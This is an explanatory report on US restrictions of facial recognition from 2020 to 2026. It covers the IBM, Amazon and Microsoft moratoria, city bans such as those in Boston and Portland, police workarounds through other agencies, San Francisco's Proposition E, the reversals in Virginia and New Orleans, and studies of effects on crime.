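|---|---|---|---|
| What the company stopped | Offering "general purpose" facial recognition and analysis software to any customer | Police use of its facial recognition | Selling facial recognition to US police departments |
| Duration | No end date | One year | Until a national law "grounded in human rights" |
| What remained allowed | Support for existing clients; products that are not "general purpose" | Use by groups that search for trafficking victims and missing children | Sales to customers other than US police departments |
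| Stated reason | Opposition to mass surveillance, racial profiling and rights violations | To give Congress time to pass rules | A need to listen, learn and do more, with a national law to govern the technology |

The detail about IBM's existing clients comes from ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*. IBM's promise was the broadest because it applied to shops and foreign governments as well as police, but it covered only "general purpose" software, so IBM could still build software for a single customer.

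None of the three was a major supplier of facial recognition to American police. Smith said that Microsoft did not supply it to any US police department, so his promise ended no sales. IBM made little money from the technology, according to WRAL TechWire. Amazon did have police customers, and its announcement came two years after the ACLU published the records about Washington County and Orlando. The ACLU's Nicole Ozer welcomed Amazon's decision but noted how long it had taken. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, called it a "public relations stunt" (Vanian, 2020, *Amazon bars police from using its facial recognition technology for a year*).

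Police bought facial recognition mostly from specialists such as NEC, Idemia, Rank One and DataWorks Plus. Another supplier was Clearview AI, a New York startup that had copied billions of photos from websites and social media so that police could search them for a face. In January 2020 it told The New York Times that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using its product in the previous year. The three announcements bound none of these suppliers, so police could have run the same search that led to Williams after they were made.

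Smith acknowledged the problem, saying that if all responsible companies ceded the market to those "not prepared to make a stand," the result would not necessarily serve the country or its Black residents. He asked Congress to act. His argument also gives a reason to doubt that voluntary promises help much, since a company that refuses to sell loses revenue while the police can buy from somebody else.

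### What became of the promises

Amazon narrowed its moratorium almost at once. On June 16, Jimmy Gomez, a California congressman and one of the 28 false matches in the ACLU's test, wrote to Jeff Bezos to ask how the moratorium would work. He complained that Amazon had largely ignored his questions about Rekognition for nearly two years. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* compared archived copies of Amazon's terms of service. The copy from June 24 did not mention the moratorium, and the copy from June 26 limited it to police use "in connection with criminal investigations," a condition that was not in the original announcement.

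In May 2021, Amazon extended the moratorium until further notice, according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). It remained in the AWS service terms dated May 11, 2026, which bar "police departments" from using Rekognition to compare faces in criminal investigations, except to find missing people. Separate rules require "law enforcement agencies" that use the same feature in criminal investigations to train their staff, have a person examine the evidence independently before acting on an identification, and tell the public how they use the technology. Those rules would have little purpose if the moratorium covered every such agency, so the terms seem to allow federal investigators to use the feature, though not explicitly.

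FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reported in January 2024 that the FBI was in an early phase of using Rekognition to find nudity, weapons and explosives in images. Neither Amazon nor the Justice Department would tell FedScoop whether the FBI had access to facial recognition. Amazon told Computer Weekly that Rekognition has many features unrelated to faces and that nothing in the disclosure showed a violation. That is true, but Amazon did not say whether its moratorium on police use of facial recognition applies to the FBI. Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition* reported that Charles Forrest, a former Amazon employee, alleged in a British lawsuit that the company had sold Rekognition to UK police, which Amazon denied.

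Microsoft kept its promise and added further restrictions. In 2022, it began requiring new customers to apply for access to facial recognition. It later banned police anywhere in the world from using real-time facial recognition on body or dashboard cameras to identify people in uncontrolled settings. Biometric Update reported that it also turned down a California police department that wanted to use the technology this way. As of June 2026, Congress had not passed the national law that Smith wanted, and Microsoft's product documentation still barred use by or for US police departments. Anyone setting up the service had to agree to that condition. Governments could use the service to find missing people, respond to life-threatening emergencies, and help prosecute or defend a suspect whom police had already caught.

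IBM later returned to the facial recognition business. In July 2023 the British government published a notice of a contract with IBM for a national system to match fingerprints and faces. Wilding reported in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* that the contract was worth £54.7 million and that later stages of the system would provide facial recognition to immigration officials and then to police. The contract runs for five years, with options for three more, according to UKAuthority. IBM told Wilding that it had kept its promise because the system was not for mass surveillance and could not accept video, which is normally needed to pick faces out of a crowd.

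That defense fits the exact words of Krishna's letter better than it fits the position IBM took a few months later. In September 2020, IBM described one-to-many matching as the type of facial recognition most likely to be used for mass surveillance and racial profiling, and it later agreed to build that type for the British. Krishna's post disappeared from IBM's website in early 2022, more than a year before the British contract, according to TechSpot.

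### Boston's ordinance

Boston councilors Michelle Wu and Ricardo Arroyo introduced the city's ban on May 6, 2020, before Floyd's death. Privacy SOS's *Overwhelming Support For Banning Face Surveillance In Boston* describes a four-hour hearing in June at which the ACLU of Massachusetts, the teachers' union, the Muslim Justice League and Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League supported the ban. Arroyo argued that the technology had an obvious racial bias and could frighten people away from protests. All 13 councilors voted for the ban on June 24, Gizmodo (2020) reported. Mayor Marty Walsh signed it on June 30, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Boston City Departments Can No Longer Use Facial Recognition*.

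The full text of Boston's ordinance appears in the City Council's *Report of Committee Chair* (2020). The ordinance bars the city and anyone acting for it, including contractors, from obtaining, retaining, possessing, accessing or using facial recognition or information derived from it. The city also may not hire a third party to do any of this. As in Somerville, the definition of facial recognition covers identification, verification and "capturing information about an individual" from the face.

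Police may still use facial recognition evidence about a specific crime, provided that it was not generated "by or at the request of Boston or any Boston official." The committee added that condition after reviewing changes that Arroyo and EFF had suggested. With it, Boston closed the gap that San Francisco's December 2019 amendment had arguably opened. Detectives can act on a name that a shop's own software turned up, as they can in San Francisco, but they cannot send a still from the shop's camera to the state police and ask for a search, as Detroit's detectives did in the Williams case.

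The other exceptions let employees unlock phones and tablets with their faces and let police hold a device as evidence. The city may also use software that automatically blurs faces in recordings, as long as the software cannot recognize them. It must still comply with a federal law on missing children. The police also wanted to keep BriefCam, a program that summarizes hours of video and searches it for objects, and told the committee that their license allowed them to switch off its facial recognition. The ordinance does not mention BriefCam, and its ban on possessing any software that performs facial recognition could be read to cover the program even with the feature off. The police complained, correctly, that the section on exceptions was vague.

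The committee's report also describes an amendment as extending the ban to private surveillance under a government permit. But the ordinance forbids only permits that authorize someone to use facial recognition "on behalf of" the city. A store or a federal agency could use the technology for its own purposes.

Anyone can sue for a court order and recover legal fees if they win, but the ordinance provides no damages. Employees who break the rules may face retraining, suspension or dismissal. The ordinance had little immediate effect because the police were not using facial recognition. Their commissioner, William Gross, had told the council, "Until this technology is 100%, I'm not interested in it," according to Courthouse News.

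### Portland, Oregon, and private businesses

On September 9, 2020, the city council in Portland, Oregon, unanimously passed two ordinances. One barred city bureaus, including the police, from acquiring or using facial recognition, and took effect immediately. The other, now Chapter 34.10 of the city code, barred private entities from using it in places of public accommodation, starting January 1, 2021. It was the first American city ban to cover private businesses.

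A place of public accommodation is a business or service open to the public, such as a shop, restaurant, hotel or theater. The chapter excludes homes, private clubs and other distinctly private places, so a company could probably still use facial recognition at the door of an office that the public never enters. Government agencies do not count as private entities.

The chapter defines face recognition as a search for one face in a collection of images, which is identification. It then defines face recognition *technologies* as processes that use face recognition to help identify or verify a person, detect or describe their features, or capture information about them from the face. On the better reading, a hotel that only checked each guest's face against the guest's passport photo would be breaking the law. The hotel could argue that it was not searching a collection, but the chapter exempts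 unlocking one's own phone, which also involves a single comparison, and that exemption would be unnecessary if the ban did not cover verification.

The exceptions cover personal and employer-issued devices, face detection in social media apps, and any use that a business needs to comply with federal, state or local law. They do not cover theft prevention, the main reason a shop would want the technology. At some Portland locations, Jacksons Food Stores, a convenience store chain, had installed cameras that scanned customers' faces before unlocking the door. Business groups objected that the ban would take away a useful security tool and wanted a narrower law. OneZero, a technology publication, reported that Amazon had spent $24,000 lobbying the city over the proposals, the same year it asked Congress to regulate facial recognition.

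A narrower law could have let shops search for people they had already caught stealing, if they posted signs at the entrance and offered a way to appeal. That would have answered much of the security objection. But a shop looking for ten known thieves has to scan every customer, and a customer whom the software wrongly matches may be turned away from the only grocery store nearby. Shops also have no equivalent of a warrant or a trial that might reveal a mistake.

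The chapter relies on private lawsuits for enforcement. A person injured by a material violation can recover their actual losses or $1,000 for each day of the violation, whichever is greater, along with legal fees. A store that ran the software for 100 days could owe a single successful plaintiff $100,000. That is a serious deterrent for a business that expects to be caught, but as under the 2019 bans, a customer may never learn of a violation, because the chapter does not require businesses to disclose what their cameras do.

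### The spread to other cities

Portland, Maine, banned city use of facial recognition in August 2020, and in November its voters replaced the ban with a stronger one. The new version lets people sue for damages, with the same minimum as in Somerville.

Minneapolis, where Floyd was killed, passed a ban by unanimous vote on February 12, 2021. Its police had used Clearview, so the ban ended an existing practice, unlike Boston's. On June 1, 2021, King County, Washington, became the first county to pass a ban. It covers the sheriff's office and other county agencies but not the police of Seattle or other cities in the county.

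In June 2021 Baltimore's city council voted to bar businesses, residents and most city agencies from using facial recognition, except in systems that control access to buildings. The law did not cover the police department, which was then legally a state agency outside the council's authority, so private companies faced stricter rules than the police. A violation was a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1,000 and up to a year in jail, which was much harsher than in Portland, where violators faced lawsuits. The law was a moratorium that expired at the end of 2022.

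Published totals vary because people count different things, even within Massachusetts. The preamble to Boston's ordinance lists four Massachusetts communities with bans (Springfield, Somerville, Brookline and Cambridge), while the ACLU's *Boston Bans Face Recognition Surveillance* (2020), published the day of the vote, lists those four and Northampton. Both lists include Springfield, although its measure was a moratorium. Easthampton was due to vote a week after Boston, according to WBZ NewsRadio's *Boston To Ban Face Surveillance Technology*.

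By December 31, 2021, at least 20 local governments had passed a ban or moratorium:

- **2019:** San Francisco, Somerville, Oakland, Berkeley, Brookline and Northampton.
- **2020:** Cambridge, Springfield, Santa Cruz, Boston, Easthampton, Portland (Maine), Jackson (Mississippi), Portland (Oregon), Madison and New Orleans.
- **2021:** Minneapolis, King County, Baltimore and Bellingham (Washington).

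Without the moratoria in Springfield and Baltimore, the total is 18. Adding smaller towns and council resolutions brings it to about two dozen. Some lists also include states such as Virginia, or cities that only require the council's approval before police use the technology. Later counts may drop places that have since changed their laws, as New Orleans and Virginia did in 2022.

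## 2022 to 2026: evasion, repeal and the bans that remain

### Searches by other agencies

A ban on city use leaves other agencies free to run the same searches. In 2021 The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* reviewed 17 local bans and found that officials in six cities said police could still get results from outside sources: Pittsburgh, Boston, Madison, Alameda in California, and Northampton and Easthampton in Massachusetts. Pittsburgh's law exempts databases and technology run by another government entity. Councilman Ricky Burgess voted for it under protest, telling his colleagues, "This does not stop facial recognition." In Alameda, an assistant city manager testified that the city would not pay for the software or seek it out, but could benefit from it if the FBI joined the investigation of a crime spree.

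Police departments differed on whose facial recognition evidence they would accept. Easthampton's would take it from another police agency but not from a business, while Madison's said officers could use what businesses gave them. Northampton's chief, Jody Kasper, said her department could use both. Chad Marlow, an ACLU lawyer, replied that Northampton's law forbids spending any resources on facial recognition, including staff time, and has no exceptions. An aide to Michelle Wu confirmed that Boston's police might get results through other agencies, although Boston's ordinance allows this only if no city official asked for the search.

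In September 2020, San Francisco's police faced the question of whether the city's ban let them use a facial recognition match made by another agency. They had sent other agencies a bulletin with a photo of a person suspected of firing a gun. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a partnership of federal, state and local agencies, ran a facial recognition search and sent back a name. City officials objected that the ban prevented police from using the name. The department said that several officers had already recognized the suspect, and that in future it could not use any identification obtained with facial recognition.

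San Francisco's law excuses results that a department receives without requesting them, and the bulletin asked only for help identifying someone. But Mike Sena, the center's director, told The Markup that the center runs a facial recognition search whenever it gets an identification request. Once a police department knows that, sending the center a bulletin amounts to asking for a search. Sena defended the practice, saying his job was to help find criminals in any city and the worst thing he could do was "hold onto a potential match."

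Some officers directly asked other agencies to run searches for them. A 2024 Washington Post investigation, summarized in Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others to do*, found that San Francisco police had outsourced at least five searches, some to the regional center and others to police in neighboring Daly City, and that none succeeded. Austin, Texas, barred city employees from using facial recognition or information obtained from it, but its police made 13 requests to a neighboring department, and some of the searches led to arrests.

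Austin officers emailed David Wilson, a policeman in the suburb of Leander, which had a Clearview account and no ban. Clearview forbids police customers to share access to their accounts, but Wilson ran the searches himself and emailed back most of the results. Austin's city council said it had not known about the complaint, and the city began an investigation.

These numbers are small and include only the searches that left a record. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, said police were "using it but not saying they are using it." The searches also show that the wording of a ban matters less than whether anyone checks that police follow it. Austin's rule covered information as well as software, but the city's officers still sent their requests.

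### The Secure Justice lawsuit

San Francisco's police later admitted to six violations and blamed most of them on two officers, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*. In July 2024 Secure Justice, a nonprofit run by Brian Hofer, who had helped draft the ordinance, sued the city. The nonprofit alleges that the violations were more widespread than the police admit and that the department failed for four years to submit 42 required policies on how it uses surveillance equipment. Hofer counts at least 60 violations of the ordinance in all and says the police ignored every notice he sent asking them to fix the problems.

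Secure Justice wants a court order against further use of facial recognition and an audit by the city's Department of Police Accountability covering the past five years, according to KALW's *A recent lawsuit claims SFPD is violating facial recognition bans*. The complaint also covers other agencies and equipment, including a device that counts park visitors. KALW also reported that the complaint cites a study that found a 35% error rate in "identifying" darker-skinned women. The study appears to be *Gender Shades*, which measured errors in gender classification, not in police searches.

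The city might defend the outsourced searches with the narrow reading of its December 2019 amendment, under which the ban covers only results produced on the city's own equipment. That defense is awkward because the department said in 2021 that it could not use outside identifications and later admitted that officers had broken the ban by seeking them. In July 2026, Hofer told 48 Hills that the case was still in litigation (*What happened to SF's privacy culture?*).

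### Proposition E

Mayor London Breed said that the 2019 ordinance had "hobbled law enforcement." She put Proposition E on the ballot for March 5, 2024, and it passed with 54% of the vote, according to Xpress Magazine.

Under the San Francisco Administrative Code as amended by the measure, police may start using a new surveillance technology before the Board of Supervisors approves it if they submit a policy within a year. They may keep using it after that unless the board votes to disapprove. The measure also removed police drones and public safety cameras from the surveillance ordinance.

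Even before the vote, people disagreed about whether the ballot measure would allow facial recognition. According to the official ballot summary, a "yes" vote would let police install cameras without approval, "including those with facial recognition technology." Mission Local reported that EFF's lawyers believed the ban would still apply, and that the City Attorney's Office declined to explain its reading.

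EFF has the better argument about the one-year rule. As with the emergency clause, the ban overrides the rest of the chapter, and the one-year rule is not among its listed exceptions, so a police department that bought face-matching software for its detectives could not defend the purchase as a trial. The law is less clear on cameras and drones, because under Proposition E the chapter "shall not apply" to police use of them, and the ban is part of the chapter. A court could hold that the ban overrides this exemption too, or that the ban has no force where the chapter does not apply. California courts look at ballot materials when a measure is ambiguous, so the summary would help the police.

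The measure's supporters wanted officers to be able to try new equipment without a long approval process. Chris Larsen, a technology billionaire who helped pay for the campaign, said that cameras in troubled places would be a "force multiplier" for a short-staffed department. He did not want as much surveillance as London and New York have, and he thought a 30-day limit on keeping footage was a sufficient safeguard. Matthew Guariglia of EFF answered that police did not need to "gut" oversight to get new technology. The supervisors had already approved live police monitoring of private cameras in 2022 under the old rules.

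The police have used their new freedom mostly for other equipment. By March 2026 they had acquired 98 drones. In October 2024 they began testing projectiles that attach a GPS tracker to a fleeing car, and the supervisors approved the policy for the trackers in April 2026 (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, *Police Surveillance Technology Policy for Electronic Location Tracking Devices*, 2026). By then officers had been free to use them for about 17 months.

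The supervisors have loosened the ordinance too. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Surveillance Technology Ordinance Amendments* (2024) reduced reporting duties and let departments write their own surveillance policies, which a city technology committee had previously written. In July 2026 the board voted 7 to 4 for a 362-page cleanup of the city code. The city attorney's staff had prepared the bill with an AI tool that looked for redundancies. The bill requires audits of surveillance technology every five years instead of every year, Mission Local (2026) reported. Supervisor Jackie Fielder objected that frequent audits were crucial to civil liberties. Another opponent, Myrna Melgar, agreed with the changes but thought the bill too broad for a single vote.

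### Dorsey's proposal on legal fees

On September 30, 2025, Supervisor Matt Dorsey introduced a bill to repeal the provision that makes the city pay the legal fees of people who sue under the ordinance and win. Rafael Mandelman, the board's president, and Stephen Sherrill joined him. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Dorsey called the provision a "legislate-and-litigate" shakedown because Hofer had helped write the law and his group could now collect fees under it. He said baseless suits had already cost taxpayers hundreds of thousands of dollars. EFF and the ACLU had earlier sued over police use of a business district's cameras during the 2020 protests, but a court threw out the case and they lost again on appeal.

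EFF replied that such fee awards are routine in civil rights, labor and environmental law, because residents usually need a lawyer to enforce a law and officials are often reluctant to report their colleagues. Aaron Peskin, who had sponsored the 2019 ordinance and had since left the board, said it was the wrong time to undermine laws against government spying, according to 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance*.

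Dorsey's complaint about baseless suits is a weak reason for this repeal, since plaintiffs who lose collect nothing and the city would still have to pay for its own defense under his bill. His point about self-dealing is fairer. But the ordinance offers no damages, so without fees a successful plaintiff would get only a court order and would have to pay their own lawyer, and few people would sue. When 48 Hills described in July 2026 how the city had weakened the law, it named Proposition E and not Dorsey's bill, which suggests that the repeal had not taken effect.

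### Virginia, New Orleans and California

Elsewhere, lawmakers openly reversed or abandoned restrictions. In 2021 Virginia's legislature voted to bar local police from using facial recognition unless a later state law authorized it. That authorization came a year later, and from July 2022 police could again use the technology to search for suspects, crime victims and missing people, among other uses. Supporters argued that rules would protect the public while giving detectives back a useful tool. The law forbids live tracking of people in public and the use of a match as probable cause for a warrant.

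Virginia also requires the software to have scored at least 98% "true positives" in NIST's tests, with little variation between demographic groups. This rate measures how often the software finds a correct match when one exists, but doesn't count false matches like the one that led to Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit.

New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020, after its police admitted using it through outside agencies. In July 2022, with murders rising and the police short of officers, the council voted 4 to 2 to allow the technology in investigations of violent crime. Mayor LaToya Cantrell and the police had asked for the change. Opponents on the council and at civil liberties groups warned that the change would lead to arrests of innocent Black residents.

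The early results matched neither side's predictions. Politico reported in October 2023 that police had completed 15 searches in about ten months, nearly all of them for Black suspects. Nine found no match, and three of the six matches were wrong. Police made one arrest. Advocates of repeal had said the technology would help police deal with a wave of violence, but 15 searches could hardly have helped much. There was also no report of a wrongful arrest, perhaps because officers had to find other evidence before acting on a match.

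California's moratorium on facial recognition in police body cameras began in January 2020. Its author, Assemblyman Phil Ting, was one of 26 state legislators whom Rekognition had wrongly matched with mugshots in an ACLU test. He had wanted a permanent ban, but the final law was limited to three years. A bill to make it permanent failed in the state senate in 2022 amid opposition from police groups, and the moratorium expired on January 1, 2023. Unlike in Virginia and New Orleans, lawmakers did not have to vote to allow the technology.

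### Project NOLA

New Orleans's 2022 rules allowed police to search for a suspect's face after a violent crime, but not to scan crowds. But a local nonprofit, Project NOLA, ran its own network of cameras on homes and businesses, and in May 2025 The Washington Post revealed that more than 200 of the cameras could recognize faces. The software compared passersby with a watchlist of wanted people. When it found a match, it sent an alert with the person's location to police officers' phones.

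This was the live identification that supporters of the early bans had feared most, and it had operated for about two years. The police did not own the cameras or the software, and they left the resulting arrests out of the facial recognition reports the council required. Anne Kirkpatrick, the police superintendent, paused the alerts in April 2025, shortly before the story appeared, while her department checked whether they were legal.

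Bryan Lagarde, the founder of Project NOLA, argued that the alerts helped catch dangerous people in a city with too few police. The ACLU called for an end to the arrangement because a private group was choosing whom to put on the watchlist and no elected official had approved it. In response, council members considered an ordinance that would make it legal for police to use live facial recognition, with reporting requirements. Supporters argued that regulating the technology openly was better than leaving police to use it in secret without rules. The same argument had prevailed in 2022, but the rules adopted then had not prevented the secret use.

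### Effects on crime and arrests

Two studies by Thaddeus Johnson of Georgia State University and his colleagues have measured what happens when police adopt facial recognition, though neither measures the effect of a ban. The first, *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests* (2022), compared more than 1,000 American cities and found larger gaps between Black and white arrest rates where police used the technology. This kind of comparison cannot show whether the technology or the larger gaps came first. Departments that already arrested many Black residents may have been more likely to buy the software.

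The second study, *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2024), had a stronger design. It followed 268 cities from 1997 to 2020 and compared changes in cities that adopted facial recognition with changes over the same years in cities that did not. Adoption was associated with lower rates of homicide and other serious violence, and the study found no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violent crimes. Its main weakness is that a department may adopt facial recognition while also installing better cameras or hiring more detectives, and the estimated effect of the software would then include the effects of those changes.

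The second result does not show that bans raise violent crime. Boston's police were not using facial recognition when the city banned it, and San Francisco's had stopped testing it two years before their city's ban, so neither ban took away a tool that police were using. San Francisco's 30% fall in crime in 2025 does not settle the question either. Its police credit surveillance technology, meaning drones, cameras and license-plate readers, but crime was also falling nationally.

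Wrongful arrests have continued in places without bans. In November 2022 police in Georgia arrested Randal Reid on a warrant from Jefferson Parish, next to New Orleans, for a theft in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. A detective there had relied on a Clearview match, and Reid spent six days in jail. In April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. In 2024 the Post counted at least seven innocent people who had been arrested after facial recognition searches, six of them Black, according to Biometric Update. The true number is probably higher, because prosecutors in many places do not have to tell defendants that police used the software.

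### The law in late 2026

Most of the early bans remain in force, although the political mood that produced them has changed. In 2024, the Security Industry Association counted bans in 21 cities and counties in 11 states, plus the state of Vermont. That was about as many as in 2021, despite the reversal in New Orleans and the end of Baltimore's moratorium. San Francisco's ban survived Proposition E, at least for searches that do not involve police cameras or drones. Milwaukee added a ban on police use in February 2026.

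Private businesses can still use facial recognition in most of the country. Portland, Oregon, restricts them, and a bill in New York City would also restrict them. In September 2026, members of Congress reintroduced a bill for a federal moratorium. Earlier versions, the first from June 2020, would have stopped federal agencies from using the technology and withheld some grants from states and cities that did not adopt similar limits.

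Without such a law, federal agents can use facial recognition even in cities that ban their own police from using it, because cities cannot regulate the federal government. Immigration agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which the news site 404 Media revealed in June 2025. An agent points the phone at someone on the street, and the app searches government photo databases for the face. A city with a ban can still order its own police not to take part.
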